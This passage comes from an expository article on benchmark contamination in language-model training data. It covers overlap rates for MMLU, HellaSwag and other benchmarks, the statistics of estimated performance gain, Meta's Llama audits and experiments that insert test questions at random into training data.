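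This explains where the copies came from but not why the filter kept them when it removed most other pages. Godey and colleagues tested whether quality filters favour pages that look like benchmark questions. They took 15 questions from MMLU, 10 from GPQA and 10 from the maths benchmark GSM8K, and turned each into a short document with the question, its solution and any answer options. They mixed these 35 documents with 99,965 ordinary web pages and ranked all 100,000 with four quality classifiers.

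The classifier behind DCLM-baseline ranked every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. Its developers trained it to prefer synthetic instructions with responses and popular posts from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Both resemble a short question with a direct answer. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, which scores text for educational value, also ranked the questions high, though less consistently. Godey and colleagues trained their own classifier to score text for accuracy, clarity and general usefulness, and it didn't noticeably favour the benchmark questions.

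If a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages and these include all the benchmark pages, the benchmark pages become 20 times as common in the remaining data. A model trained on a fixed number of tokens would then be trained on them about 20 times as often. This is an idealised case, because the 35 documents contained only a question and its solution, while a real quiz page also has menus, advertisements and other questions, which could lower its rank.

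A comparison of real corpora shows a similar pattern. Kim and colleagues found matching text for 1.39% of MMLU items in their sample of FineWeb-Edu, 0.64% in DCLM, 0.58% in OpenWebText and 0.37% in C4. The two corpora filtered with classifiers that favour explanations or educational text had the highest rates, and C4, which is filtered with simple rules, had the lowest. However, the gap between DCLM and OpenWebText is small, and documents in the four corpora may differ in length.

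Using the same search, Godey and colleagues found 1% of MMLU questions in the training data of the first OLMo and 24% in that of its successor, OLMo 2. The developers had filtered each dataset with a different quality classifier. Godey and colleagues ran their ranking experiment to explain the increase, and the result makes the change of classifier a plausible cause. But the two datasets also contain different web pages, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase is due to the classifier.

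### Growth over time

For most benchmarks, the clearest evidence that overlap has grown comes from Li, who applied the same rule to two periods, 2017 to 2020 and October 2020 to October 2023. MMLU's overlap rate roughly tripled from the first period to the second. Rates for the exam-based benchmarks rose by up to 21 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for CommonsenseQA and 0.2 for WinoGrande.

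It is unclear how much HellaSwag's overlap rate rose between the two periods. Li reports an increase of 8.3 points, but also gives 8.3% as the rate itself in a comparison with Meta's audit of Llama 2, where the earlier period applied. If the rate was 8.3% in the earlier period and 12.4% in the later one, it rose by only about 4 points.

The increase for exam questions is too large to be an accident, but Li's method probably exaggerates it. Li ran both searches in 2023, when some pages from 2017 had already disappeared or changed. Bing may also have given an old page a newer date if someone had edited it. Both effects would lower the measured rate for the earlier period.

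Comparing the Pile with DCLM-baseline is less useful for measuring how overlap grows over time. The overlap rate for ARC-Challenge is 1.8% in the Pile and 34.1% in DCLM-baseline. DCLM-baseline has later text, but it is also 13 times as large, and its makers selected pages differently.

The monthly crawls of 2025 show no steady rise. These are the bulletin's figures for five multiple-choice benchmarks, with GSM8K added because it has the largest swing:

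| Benchmark | January | February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.5% | 9.0% | 12.1% | 11.5% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 11.9% | 4.0% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 14.6% | 30.2% | 13.2% | 13.4% | 13.2% | 12.2% |
| Social IQa | 0.2% | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| GPQA | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| GSM8K | 5.0% | 0.8% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 7.3% |

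GPQA came out after the last crawl in DCLM-baseline, so its overlap rate did rise from zero. But the 2025 rates amount to 3 to 12 of its 448 questions, and a few blog posts could account for the monthly changes.

The large swings probably occur because one page or file can contain most of a benchmark, so the rate jumps when a crawl includes it and falls when the next crawl misses it. In May 2025, the rate jumped to 74.2% for GSM8K and 72.8% for MGSM, a benchmark of translated GSM8K problems, which suggests a common source. The February peak for OpenBookQA can't be due to crawl size, because that month's crawl was smaller than those of January and March.

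A rate from a single crawl is a poor estimate of overlap for a model trained on several. If a developer used all six crawls without filtering them, the training data would contain at least 30.2% of OpenBookQA, the highest monthly rate. The total could be much higher if each crawl contained different questions. An auditor can find the true figure by combining the lists of flagged questions, but not from the monthly percentages alone.

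### Why HellaSwag ranges from 0% to 85%

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the highest figure for HellaSwag, with 85% of the benchmark contaminated. Meta counted how many tokens of each item were inside runs of eight tokens that also occurred in the pretraining data. It set a separate threshold for each benchmark, based on where overlap had the clearest effect on scores. Meta's audit of Llama 2 a year earlier had found that 8.4% of HellaSwag was contaminated.

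Other audits have produced a wide range of figures in between:

| Audit | Text searched for | What had to match | Overlap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram mini, DCLM-baseline | Context only | At least 80% of 50-character strings | 0% |
| The same search with a lower threshold | Context only | At least 20% of 50-character strings | 34.1% |
| Balepur and colleagues | Context and correct ending | A page with the multiple-choice question | 0% |
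| GPT-3 | Whole item | One run of 8 to 13 words | 1.5% |
| Li | Context and correct ending | Most of the words, roughly in order | 12.4% |
| Godey and colleagues, OLMo 2 data | Last sentence of the context and correct ending | The whole string, exactly | 19% of WikiHow items |
| Llama 3 | Item tokens | Enough tokens inside runs of eight | 85% |

The first two rows of the table differ only in the threshold, so the threshold accounts for the difference in their overlap rates. Many HellaSwag contexts are therefore partly in DCLM-baseline, although the search found no nearly complete copies.

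The overlap rate also depends on which text is searched for. Godey and colleagues searched for a shorter passage, the last sentence of the context plus the correct ending, and found an exact copy for 19% of the HellaSwag items from WikiHow. Half of the matched items had 12 or more copies. This shows that web corpora contain a good deal of HellaSwag's source text word for word.

Their result is also surprisingly close to Li's figure. Godey and colleagues report model accuracy for the whole benchmark and for each of its two sources, which implies that about two thirds of the items come from WikiHow. If no items from video captions matched, the 19% of WikiHow items that did would make up about 13% of HellaSwag, compared with Li's 12.4%. Both searches included the correct ending, but the close agreement is partly luck because Li searched for the whole context and allowed for small edits.

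Formatting is the most likely reason that complete contexts don't match. In HellaSwag, many of the contexts from WikiHow contain labels in square brackets that mark headings and steps. The original articles have no such labels, so any search string that includes one will fail to match. A 50-character string covers about nine words, so a label in the middle of a context breaks about nine overlapping strings. A 40-word context has roughly 31 strings, so two labels in the middle would leave about 13 of them, or 42%, even if the corpus contained the article unchanged. This would put the item between the two thresholds, where 341 of the 1,000 items are.

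That explanation is an inference, because Xu and colleagues don't report which strings failed. An auditor could test it by removing the labels and repeating the search. If formatting is the cause, many of the 341 items should move above 80%.

Case-sensitive matching is a weaker explanation. Godey and colleagues also required exact matches and still found 19% of the WikiHow items. Brown and colleagues ignored capitalisation in their GPT-3 audit but flagged only 1.5% of HellaSwag. Case could still matter for article titles, because WikiHow capitalises most words in a title and HellaSwag usually doesn't. This would prevent some matches at the beginning of a context, but not in the ordinary sentences that follow.

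The length of the required match probably explains part of the gap between the Llama 3 audit and the others. Eight tokens are about six words, while a 50-character string is about nine. HellaSwag describes everyday activities in plain language, so a run of six words can easily occur on an unrelated page. Meta's rule also adds up such runs from different pages. Singh and colleagues found that on PIQA, a similar benchmark of everyday tasks, raising the minimum from eight to ten tokens halved the share of items with any match. Nobody outside Meta can measure the size of this effect on HellaSwag.

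The corpus must also affect the overlap rate. The GPT-3 audit used a lenient rule, yet it flagged far fewer items than the 34.1% with partial matches in DCLM-baseline. GPT-3's training data was smaller and older, and its developers had removed some of the benchmark text. Llama 3's pretraining data had about 15 trillion tokens, roughly four times as many as DCLM-baseline. A larger corpus will contain more of the short phrases that Meta's rule counts. But the data is private, so it isn't possible to separate the effect of the corpus from that of the rule.

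The zero in Balepur and colleagues' audit instead results from how they defined a copy. They counted a page only if it presented the relevant information as a multiple-choice question. A WikiHow article doesn't do this, so they wouldn't count the source of a HellaSwag item as a copy of the item.

Infini-gram mini searched DCLM-baseline for a sample of 1,000 HellaSwag test questions and found none. An exact search would easily have found questions reposted in their original format, labels included, so this result suggests that DCLM-baseline contains such copies of at most about 0.3% of the test questions. Li found a few copies on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, but was searching for the validation questions, whose answers are public.

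Training data therefore often contains HellaSwag's source articles but rarely the benchmark itself. A reasonable estimate is that 10% to 15% of items have their context and correct ending on a web page in nearly the same words. Meta's 85% figure does not mean that Llama 3 saw 85% of the items in full.

### Shares of items and shares of documents

The same search can also produce a large or a tiny percentage, depending on what the auditor divides by. In *FLUX*, a paper describing a system for cleaning web text, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) used the Allen Institute for AI's Decon to check about 62 million documents against nine multiple-choice benchmarks. They found overlap in 243 documents, about four per million, and call this rate negligible.

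Those 243 documents contained 517 benchmark items, of which 322 came from MMLU and 82 from HellaSwag. If the 322 are all different questions, they make up about 2% of MMLU's 15,908, roughly 5,000 times the share of documents. The document rate is low because most of the web is about other things and because quiz pages often contain several questions; the 322 MMLU items were in 117 documents.

The share of benchmark items that overlap with the training data is the relevant figure for judging a benchmark score, because the number of unrelated pages in the training data does not affect the score. The share of training documents that overlap with the benchmark is useful for other purposes, such as estimating how much text a developer would lose by deleting every match.

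Even 2% would be a low estimate for a full-sized corpus. Gowtham and colleagues checked documents containing about 60 billion tokens. DCLM-baseline has 3.8 trillion, more than 60 times as many, so each question has many more chances to appear in it.

The low rates that Kim and colleagues report have the same limitation, because they come from small samples of each corpus. In each of the four samples, nine of the twelve benchmarks had matching text for fewer than 0.3% of items. HellaSwag's rate, for example, never exceeded 0.29%. The rates are shares of benchmark items, which is appropriate here, but they don't show that the full corpora are nearly free of these benchmarks.

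Kim and colleagues also counted the training, validation and test questions of each benchmark together. The combined rate can understate overlap among the test questions, which determine a model's score. It can also overstate it, because developers often publish training questions with answers and keep the test answers private.

In small benchmarks, the denominator can also make overlap rates misleading. The bulletin gives a rate of 40% for AIME 2024 in the May 2025 crawl, up from 3.3% in February. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the number that overlapped rose from 1 to 12.

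### How precise a rate is

When an auditor checks only a sample of a benchmark's questions, the overlap rate also depends on which questions were sampled. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. They sent the first 150 characters of each question to Tavily, a search service for AI systems, and examined short extracts from the top five results. They flagged a question if the extracts contained more than 30% of its 8-grams and the correct answer word for word, which gave an overlap rate of 13.8%.

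The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the rate and n is the number of questions in the sample. With p = 0.138 and n = 513, the margin is 3 percentage points. If the search made no mistakes, the true rate would probably be between 11% and 17%.

The rates for single subjects are far less precise. Reddy and Karmakar report 66.7% for philosophy, but this is based on only nine questions, six of them flagged, so the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 93%. Five other subjects had four or five flagged questions. If all 57 subjects had the same true rate of 13.8%, one or two would be expected to have at least four by chance. Some subjects therefore probably have more overlap than others, but nine questions per subject are too few to rank them.

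Taking nine questions from each subject also gives every subject equal weight, even though some MMLU subjects have many times more questions than others, so the result is an average of subject rates. An auditor can estimate the share of all MMLU questions that overlap by sampling more from the larger subjects, as Xu and colleagues did, or by weighting the results by subject size.

Neither problem explains why Balepur and colleagues found overlap for 45% of MMLU with a similar method in the same year. The rule for flagging questions is one likely reason. Reddy and Karmakar report that a further 40.7% of their questions shared some wording with the search results but didn't meet both conditions. A more lenient rule would have flagged some of these.

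The search service also affects how accurately overlap is measured. Balepur and colleagues compared several services with the labels of people who searched for 229 questions by hand on four search engines. With GPT-5 as the judge, Google's results agreed with the human labels for 71% of the questions. Tavily's agreed for 58%, barely better than the 54% that would come from labelling every question as found online. Reddy and Karmakar used a text-matching rule instead of a judge, so their error rate may differ, but they too could only match text that Tavily returned. They acknowledge that their overlap rate is best read as a lower bound.

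Google also misses copies. In the same test, Google and GPT-5 were right about 86% of the questions they flagged, but they missed roughly 44% of those that people had found. The test questions weren't a random sample, so these percentages can't be used to correct the MMLU rate. They do suggest that more than 45% of MMLU questions are on the live web.

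## Estimating how much overlap raises a score

An overlap rate is the share of questions that overlap with training data, but leaderboard readers want to know how many points that overlap adds to a score. The usual measure is the estimated performance gain (EPG), which is a model's accuracy on the whole benchmark minus its accuracy on the clean subset. This assumes that, without overlap, the model would have been as accurate on the flagged questions as on the clean ones.

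### From flagged items to points

Let f be the share of items that the audit flags. The accuracy on the whole benchmark is a weighted average:

accuracy on all items = f × accuracy on flagged items + (1 − f) × accuracy on clean items

Subtracting the accuracy on clean items from both sides gives:

EPG = f × (accuracy on flagged items − accuracy on clean items)

Suppose an audit flags 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 items. A model gets 240 of the flagged items right (80%) and 490 of the 700 clean ones (70%). Its full score is 73%, which is 3 points above its clean score, so the EPG is 3 points. That is 30% of the 10-point gap between flagged and clean items, because 30% of the items are flagged.

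The same 3 points could come from 60 flagged items on which the model does 50 points better. A gap that large would look much more like memorisation than a 10-point gap across 300 items, so an audit should report the flagged share and the gap as well as their product.

With a standard deviation of 0.44 and 700 clean items, the z-score that Singh and colleagues use is about 1.8, just short of the usual cutoff of 1.96. But that score overstates the noise. Comparing the two groups directly gives a gap of 10 points with a standard error of 2.9, so z is about 3.5, and the gap in this example is very unlikely to be due to chance.

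Copies that the audit misses make the EPG too small. Suppose 400 of a benchmark's 1,000 items were in the training data, and this exposure raised the model's accuracy on them by 10 points. The model scores 74% overall, 4 points more than it would have without the exposure. If the audit finds only 300 of the exposed items, the other 100 stay in the clean subset and raise its accuracy from 70% to 71.4%. The EPG is then 2.6 points instead of 4.

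### Meta's results for Llama 2 and Llama 3

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of models, splits each benchmark in two ways. Items with less than 20% of their tokens inside matches are "clean" and the rest "not clean". Items with at least 80% are "dirty" and the rest "not dirty". For each of the four subsets, Meta computed how many standard errors the model's accuracy was from the benchmark average. It counted a benchmark as affected by overlap only if all four differences exceeded two standard errors. These four comparisons amount to two tests, one at each threshold, because if the model scores below average on the clean items, it must score above average on the rest.

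Only HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU passed for both model sizes in the report's table. The effect on the humanities questions also raised the overall MMLU score of the 70-billion-parameter model (70B), though the score on MMLU's clean subset was only 2.00 standard errors below average. The last column gives the EPG when every item that is not clean counts as flagged.

| Benchmark and model | Clean | Not clean | Not dirty | Dirty | EPG in points |
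|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, 70B | 80.0% | 89.5% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 2.5 |
| HellaSwag, 7B | 70.5% | 81.3% | 72.4% | 83.7% | 2.8 |
| MMLU humanities, 70B | 62.2% | 82.7% | 62.7% | 85.8% | 3.1 |
| MMLU humanities, 7B | 40.8% | 54.9% | 41.1% | 56.9% | 2.1 |
| All of MMLU, 70B | 68.0% | 73.5% | 67.7% | 78.2% | 0.9 |

The larger model gained more points than the smaller one on the humanities questions but slightly fewer on HellaSwag, although Meta concluded that the larger model had benefited more. Its test statistic on HellaSwag was higher only because its accuracy was closer to 100%, where accuracy varies less from sample to sample.

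These gains depend on counting only long runs of shared tokens as matches. Meta tried minimum lengths from 10 to 50 tokens and reported the longest that still showed an effect, which was 40 for HellaSwag and 50 for MMLU. An item that shares only a 30-token run with the training data therefore counts as clean, and if that run helped the model, the EPG is too low.

A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported gains based on eight-token matches. Dividing each gain by the flagged share gives the gap between flagged and clean items, shown here for the largest model:

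| Benchmark | Flagged | EPG, 8B | EPG, 70B | EPG, 405B | Gap, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 | 17 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 15 |
| OpenBookQA | 21% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 12 |
| Social IQa | 63% | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 30% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 |
| WinoGrande | 6% | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −3 |
| AGIEval | 98% | 8.5 | 19.9 | 16.3 | 17 |

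HellaSwag's gain is more than five times OpenBookQA's, but the accuracy gaps between flagged and unflagged items are only 17 and 12 points. Most of the difference in gain comes from the share of items Meta's rule flagged. The AGIEval figures are much less reliable because they compare the full score with accuracy on just 2% of the items.

Meta's table leaves the entries for MMLU and MMLU-Pro blank because the effect is unknown. Even at higher thresholds, eight-token matches gave the items in both benchmarks overlap scores too high for a usable comparison.

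### Llama 1 and Pythia

Singh and colleagues found gains of 10 points or more on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA for the largest first-generation Llama model (65 billion parameters). Where the smaller Pythia models gained at all, they mostly gained about 2 to 8 points. There were no gains on COPA or SIQA (another name for Social IQa).

Singh and colleagues' result for MMLU is at least ten times the gain that Meta reported for Llama 2 70B. The models and training data differ, but the definition of a match differs far more. Singh and colleagues flagged nearly every ordinary item that shared eight tokens in a row with the training data, while Meta required 50. Requiring 50 tokens can leave real copies in the clean subset and hide part of the effect. Requiring only eight can flag questions about common topics, which a model may find easier whether or not it has seen them. The accuracies alone can't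 show which error is larger.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a lenient rule can pick up text that helps a model to generalise. One of their examples is a maths problem about assembling 57 toy cars and 73 motorcycles, for which the closest training text has 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. The two larger Llama models solved the problem and the two smaller ones did not, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that the match is a true positive. But larger models also solve more arithmetic problems they have never seen.

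### Li's comparison of outside models

Li used the items found through Bing to estimate the effect for models from several developers. Llama 2 70B scored 77.3% on clean HellaSwag items and 83.5% on flagged ones. On ARC-Challenge, the figures were 45.6% and 56.3%. Accuracy was nearly the same on flagged and clean MMLU items. The largest gap was on the Chinese benchmark C-Eval, where Yi 6B, a model trained on Chinese and English, scored 67.2% on clean items and 80.0% on flagged ones.

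The HellaSwag and ARC results for the base Llama models are based on very few items. Li doesn't give the subset sizes, but they can be worked out from the accuracies, because each accuracy is a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of items. The accuracies in the preprint's main table fit 115 flagged items for HellaSwag, 87 for ARC and 123 for MMLU. The standard error of an accuracy p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3.5 points for Llama 2 70B on the flagged HellaSwag items. Its 6-point gap could therefore be anywhere from about −1 to 13, and the 11-point gap on ARC anywhere from about 0 to 22.

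Even if the 6.2-point HellaSwag gap were real, it would correspond to an EPG of only about half a point, because Li gives 8.3% as the flagged share for the period that applies to the Llama models.

An appendix to the preprint also contradicts the main table. It lists HellaSwag results for the same seven base models, with accuracies consistent with 689 flagged items, and the effect is reversed for every model. In the main table, LLaMA 7B scored 3.3 points higher on items that were online with their answers than on clean items, but in the appendix it scored 5.5 points lower. The larger flagged set can't be the only reason, since the model's accuracy on clean items also differs, at 63.9% in the main table and 76.3% in the appendix.

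In the appendix, the base version of Llama 2 7B did 4.6 points worse on these items, while its chat version did 8.7 points better. Both versions have the same pretraining data, so overlap with that data is unlikely to explain the difference between them. Differences in prompts or scoring are more plausible explanations.

Li's 2024 version keeps the main table's HellaSwag and ARC results for the base models and omits the conflicting ones. It adopts the appendix's results for MMLU. It also compares its estimates for Llama 2 with Meta's and reports close agreement on HellaSwag, with inflation of 7.29% against Meta's 7.42%. But the agreement is a coincidence, because 7.42 is Meta's test statistic for the dirty subset, not a difference in accuracy. The gap in accuracy between dirty and not dirty items was 10.6 points. The MMLU figure of 2.00% also matches a test statistic, the one for the clean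 subset, while the gap was 10.5 points.

The C-Eval results are stronger because they compare 616 flagged items with 730 clean ones. Yi's gap of 12.9 points has a standard error of 2.4, and its EPG is 5.9 points. Qwen 7B's gap of 5.5 points is only just significant, and Baichuan2 7B's gap of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance, although Li describes all three models as having a significant advantage.

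### Small and negative gains

In 2026, Yang and colleagues published a clean-subset comparison for their small model IronLLM. They removed items that matched the pretraining data or closely resembled fine-tuning examples. They report the clean score minus the original, so the signs below are reversed to give the EPG.

| Benchmark | Original score | Clean score | EPG in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 42.1 | 43.1 | −1.0 |
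| MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU | 60.4 | 61.0 | −0.6 |
| CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart of MMLU | 49.4 | 49.7 | −0.3 |
| C-Eval | 47.3 | 47.0 | 0.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that contamination had little effect on their results. The figures support this for the matches they found. But the results don't include the share of items flagged on each benchmark, so they don't show whether the model memorised the flagged items. If 2% of MMLU-Redux was flagged, for example, the EPG would be only 0.8 points even if the model had memorised every flagged answer. The largest changes were on benchmarks that aren't multiple-choice, with an EPG of 1.7 points on GSM8K's maths problems and −2.3 on MBPP's programming exercises.

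A negative EPG means that the model did worse on the flagged items. Chance may explain a difference as small as IronLLM's, but Li's published MMLU results include much larger ones. On items whose question was online without its answer, Llama 2 70B scored 12 points lower than on clean items, and LLaMA 65B 15 points lower. Reading a question in advance is unlikely to lower a model's score that much. Li suggests that these questions are harder, which could be why nobody had posted a solution.

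### Copied answers or easier questions

Flagged questions can be easier than clean ones as well as harder, and if they are easier, the EPG would be positive without any memorisation. There is good reason to expect this, because teachers and quiz sites repost standard questions about well-known facts, and the same facts appear in many textbooks and articles. Older questions have had more time to spread, and they may test more basic material.

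The benchmark of 1,000 items from the earlier example shows how this works. Suppose 660 of its items are easy and 340 are hard. The model gets 90% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones right, whether or not they are flagged:

| | Flagged items | Clean items |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 216 of 240 (90%) | 378 of 420 (90%) |
| Hard | 24 of 60 (40%) | 112 of 280 (40%) |
| All | 240 of 300 (80%) | 490 of 700 (70%) |

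Overlap has no effect here, but the EPG is 3 points because easy questions make up 80% of the flagged items and only 60% of the clean ones. Testing more items would make the result more statistically significant but no more accurate.

Something similar may explain the gap on MMLU's humanities questions. They include school history questions that quote long passages from historical documents, and questions on professional law. Many of the documents are online, so a quoted passage can produce a 50-token match even if nobody has copied the question. The history questions may also be easier than the law questions because the model can read the passage during the test. Meta doesn't list the flagged items by subject, so this is only a conjecture, but anyone with the list could check it.

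HellaSwag provides more direct evidence that a gap need not come from memorisation. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced DCLM-baseline, found that most benchmarks had similar scores on the full and clean sets, but HellaSwag was a notable exception. When the researchers removed the overlapping HellaSwag examples from the training data, the model's score did not fall.

The comparison can also miss real exposure. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) applied Llama 2's four subsets to small models with known contamination, using news summarisation and questions about a passage. The clean items scored slightly lower than the others, but the dirty items didn't clearly score higher than the rest. Meta's test requires both differences, so it could have missed that a model had trained on the test data.

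### Separating difficulty from memorisation

One remedy is to give the same items to a model that never trained on the matching text. If that model also does better on the flagged items, they are probably easier. The auditor can subtract its gap from that of the exposed model:

adjusted gain = f × (gap of the exposed model − gap of the unexposed model)

Suppose that, in the example with 300 flagged items, an unexposed model gets 66% of the flagged items right and 59% of the clean ones. Subtracting its 7-point gap from the exposed model's 10-point gap leaves 3 points. The adjusted gain is therefore 0.9 points instead of 3.

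Li's C-Eval results allow a rough version of this check, because Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B trained mainly on English text. Yi did 12.9 points better on the flagged questions than on the clean ones, while Mistral did 1.7 points worse and Llama 2 only 2.1 points better. The flagged questions therefore don't seem to be easier for every model, which makes C-Eval the best evidence of inflation in Li's audit. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a question about Chinese history may be easy for any model that has read enough Chinese text, even if it never saw the question. Llama 2 scored only 31% on the clean questions, not far above guessing, and a model that guesses does equally badly on easy and hard questions.

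Unexposed models are hard to find for English benchmarks because nearly all models train on similar web pages. *ConStat* (2024) has a related weakness, since it estimates contamination by comparing a model's scores on two benchmarks with the scores of other models. It found no sign of HellaSwag inflation in the base versions of Llama 2, with estimates of −2.4 points for the 7B model and −2.0 for the 13B model. Meta's comparison had shown a gain of 2.8 points for the 7B model. Both results could be right, because if every model gained about the same amount from training on WikiHow, comparing them would not reveal it.

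Another remedy is to compare flagged and clean items of the same difficulty. The auditor needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model being tested, such as the share of students who answered each question correctly or the average accuracy of unexposed models. In the table of easy and hard items, this comparison correctly gives a gap of zero in both rows. Average accuracy across popular models would be a poor measure because an item they had all memorised would look easy, and the effect would disappear.

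Even comparing items within the same broad subject can change the result. Li's published figures for Llama 2 70B break down MMLU by subject group and compare the clean items with those whose answers were online:

| MMLU subject group | Clean items | Items online with their answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 65.8% | 79.3% | 13.5 |
| Science and maths | 57.2% | 61.5% | 4.3 |
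| Social science | 81.1% | 80.2% | −1.0 |
| Other | 73.1% | 69.0% | −4.2 |
| All | 68.8% | 71.6% | 2.8 |

The gap is small overall but large in the humanities. If memorised answers were the main cause, the other groups should show some of the same effect, unless the model had seen those questions much less often. A difference in the kinds of questions that get copied would explain the pattern at least as well. An auditor could test this by repeating the comparison within each of MMLU's 57 subjects, though many would have few flagged items.

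Auditors have also compared models of different sizes, because larger models can memorise more. A score gap that grows with model size would suggest memorisation, while a constant one would suggest that the flagged items are easier. Brown and colleagues used this argument for GPT-3 on PIQA, and the Llama 3 results for PIQA look similar, with an EPG of 8.5 points for the 8B model and 8.1 for one about 50 times larger. The EPG for HellaSwag hardly changed either. On this reasoning, much of Meta's 14-point estimate for HellaSwag comes from its rule flagging easier items rather than from memorisation.

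However, larger models are also better at the task, which also affects the gap. Singh and colleagues found that larger Llama 1 models gained more from flagged items on MMLU but somewhat less on HellaSwag and PIQA. They suggest that the larger models already got most of those two benchmarks right, leaving little room to improve. This could hide an increase in memorisation. When small models are close to guessing, the gap can grow with model size even if memorisation doesn't. On the humanities questions, the gap between clean and other items was 14 points for Llama 2 7B and 21 points for the 70B model. The small model may have been too weak to do much better on easy questions. Comparing sizes is most useful when all the models score well above chance and well below 100%.

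### Rankings on clean items

Overlap can inflate every score on a leaderboard without changing the order of the models. If model A leads model B on the full benchmark, its lead on the clean items is:

lead on clean items = lead on all items − (EPG of A − EPG of B)

Correcting for overlap changes the order of two models only if the higher-scoring model's gain from overlap exceeds the other's by more than its lead. On HellaSwag, the gains of the three Llama 3 models are within half a point of one another, so scoring them only on clean items would lower all three results by about 14 points and barely change the differences between them.

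The appendix to Li's preprint gives full and clean scores for ten Llama models. On MMLU, both scores rank the models in the same order. On HellaSwag and ARC, one pair of neighbouring models changes places each time. LLaMA 7B moves ahead of Llama 2 70B Chat on HellaSwag, by 0.6 points on the clean items. On ARC, Llama 2 70B Chat passes the 13B chat model by 0.1 points. Chance could easily account for either change. The rankings don't depend on whether flagged items are easier, but the doubts about Li's HellaSwag scores apply here too.

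Ten models from one developer are a lenient test, since their training data is likely to be similar. C-Eval offers a comparison between five models from different developers. Using Li's flagged share of 45.8%, it is possible to reconstruct their full scores:

| Model | All C-Eval items | Clean items only |
|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 58.7% | 56.2% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 55.7% | 55.1% |
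| Mistral 7B | 46.4% | 47.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.3% | 31.4% |

The models stay in the same order, but some differences shrink. Yi's lead over Qwen falls from 14 points to 11, which is still large. Qwen's lead over Baichuan2 falls from 3.0 points to 1.1. With only 730 clean items, that is too small to establish which model is better.

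## Testing whether models learned from the overlapping questions

Comparing accuracy on flagged and clean questions can't show whether a model memorised the flagged questions or found them easier, because people didn't choose at random which questions to copy onto the web. Researchers can solve this problem with an experiment in which they randomly choose which questions to include in a model's training data, train the model, and then test it on all of the questions. With enough questions, the included and excluded groups are about equally difficult, so a clear difference in accuracy must come from the exposure. Because this requires training a model, or at least continuing its training, most of these experiments use models much smaller than commercial ones.

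### Inserting questions at random

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, pooled questions from seven benchmarks: ARC-Easy, BoolQ, HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA, Social IQa and WinoGrande. They held out 10,000 questions and divided others into sets of 2,000 to 10,000, each with the same mix of benchmarks. They then inserted these sets at random positions in FineWeb-Edu text, repeating every question 4, 12, 36 or 144 times (they report 32 instead of 36 in their results). Each copy contained the question and its correct answer, worded exactly as in the later test.

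This design works only if training on one question doesn't help with another. The benchmarks contain many near-duplicates, so a model could learn the answer to a held-out question from an inserted one. PIQA, for example, has two questions about how to close a cabinet, with "push the door shut" as one answer and "shut the door" as the other. After Bordt and colleagues removed such pairs, a model that scored over 97% on its inserted questions scored 42.2% on the held-out ones, close to the 41.9% scored by a model without any inserted questions.

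The table shows the accuracy of models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. This is called the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, after a 2022 model whose developers found that this ratio made the best use of computing power.

| Parameters | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
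| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Four copies added 6 points for the smallest model and almost 16 for the two largest. The larger models in the table also trained on more text, which works against memorisation. When all models trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest.

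A single copy has a much smaller effect. Bordt and colleagues estimate from the four-copy result that it could add up to 3 points for the 774-million-parameter model. In preliminary trials with one copy, they often found differences of 1 or 2 points, which were within the margin of error. These gains apply only to the exposed questions, so if a quarter of a benchmark's questions had one copy each, a 3-point gain on them would raise the full score by less than a point.

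Models seem to need more copies when they have to write out an answer. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained models on repeated copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Up to about 10 copies, accuracy stayed near that of a model trained without the test set, and at about 100 it jumped to the maximum. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model only has to assign the right option a higher probability than the others, which takes less memorization than reproducing a solution. This probably explains the difference, but the two experiments also used different models.

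### Forgetting during later training

Most current models train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and the effect of a copy fades as training continues. For the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies spread throughout training added 18 points at 40 tokens per parameter. At 300 tokens per parameter, Bordt and colleagues could no longer measure any gain.

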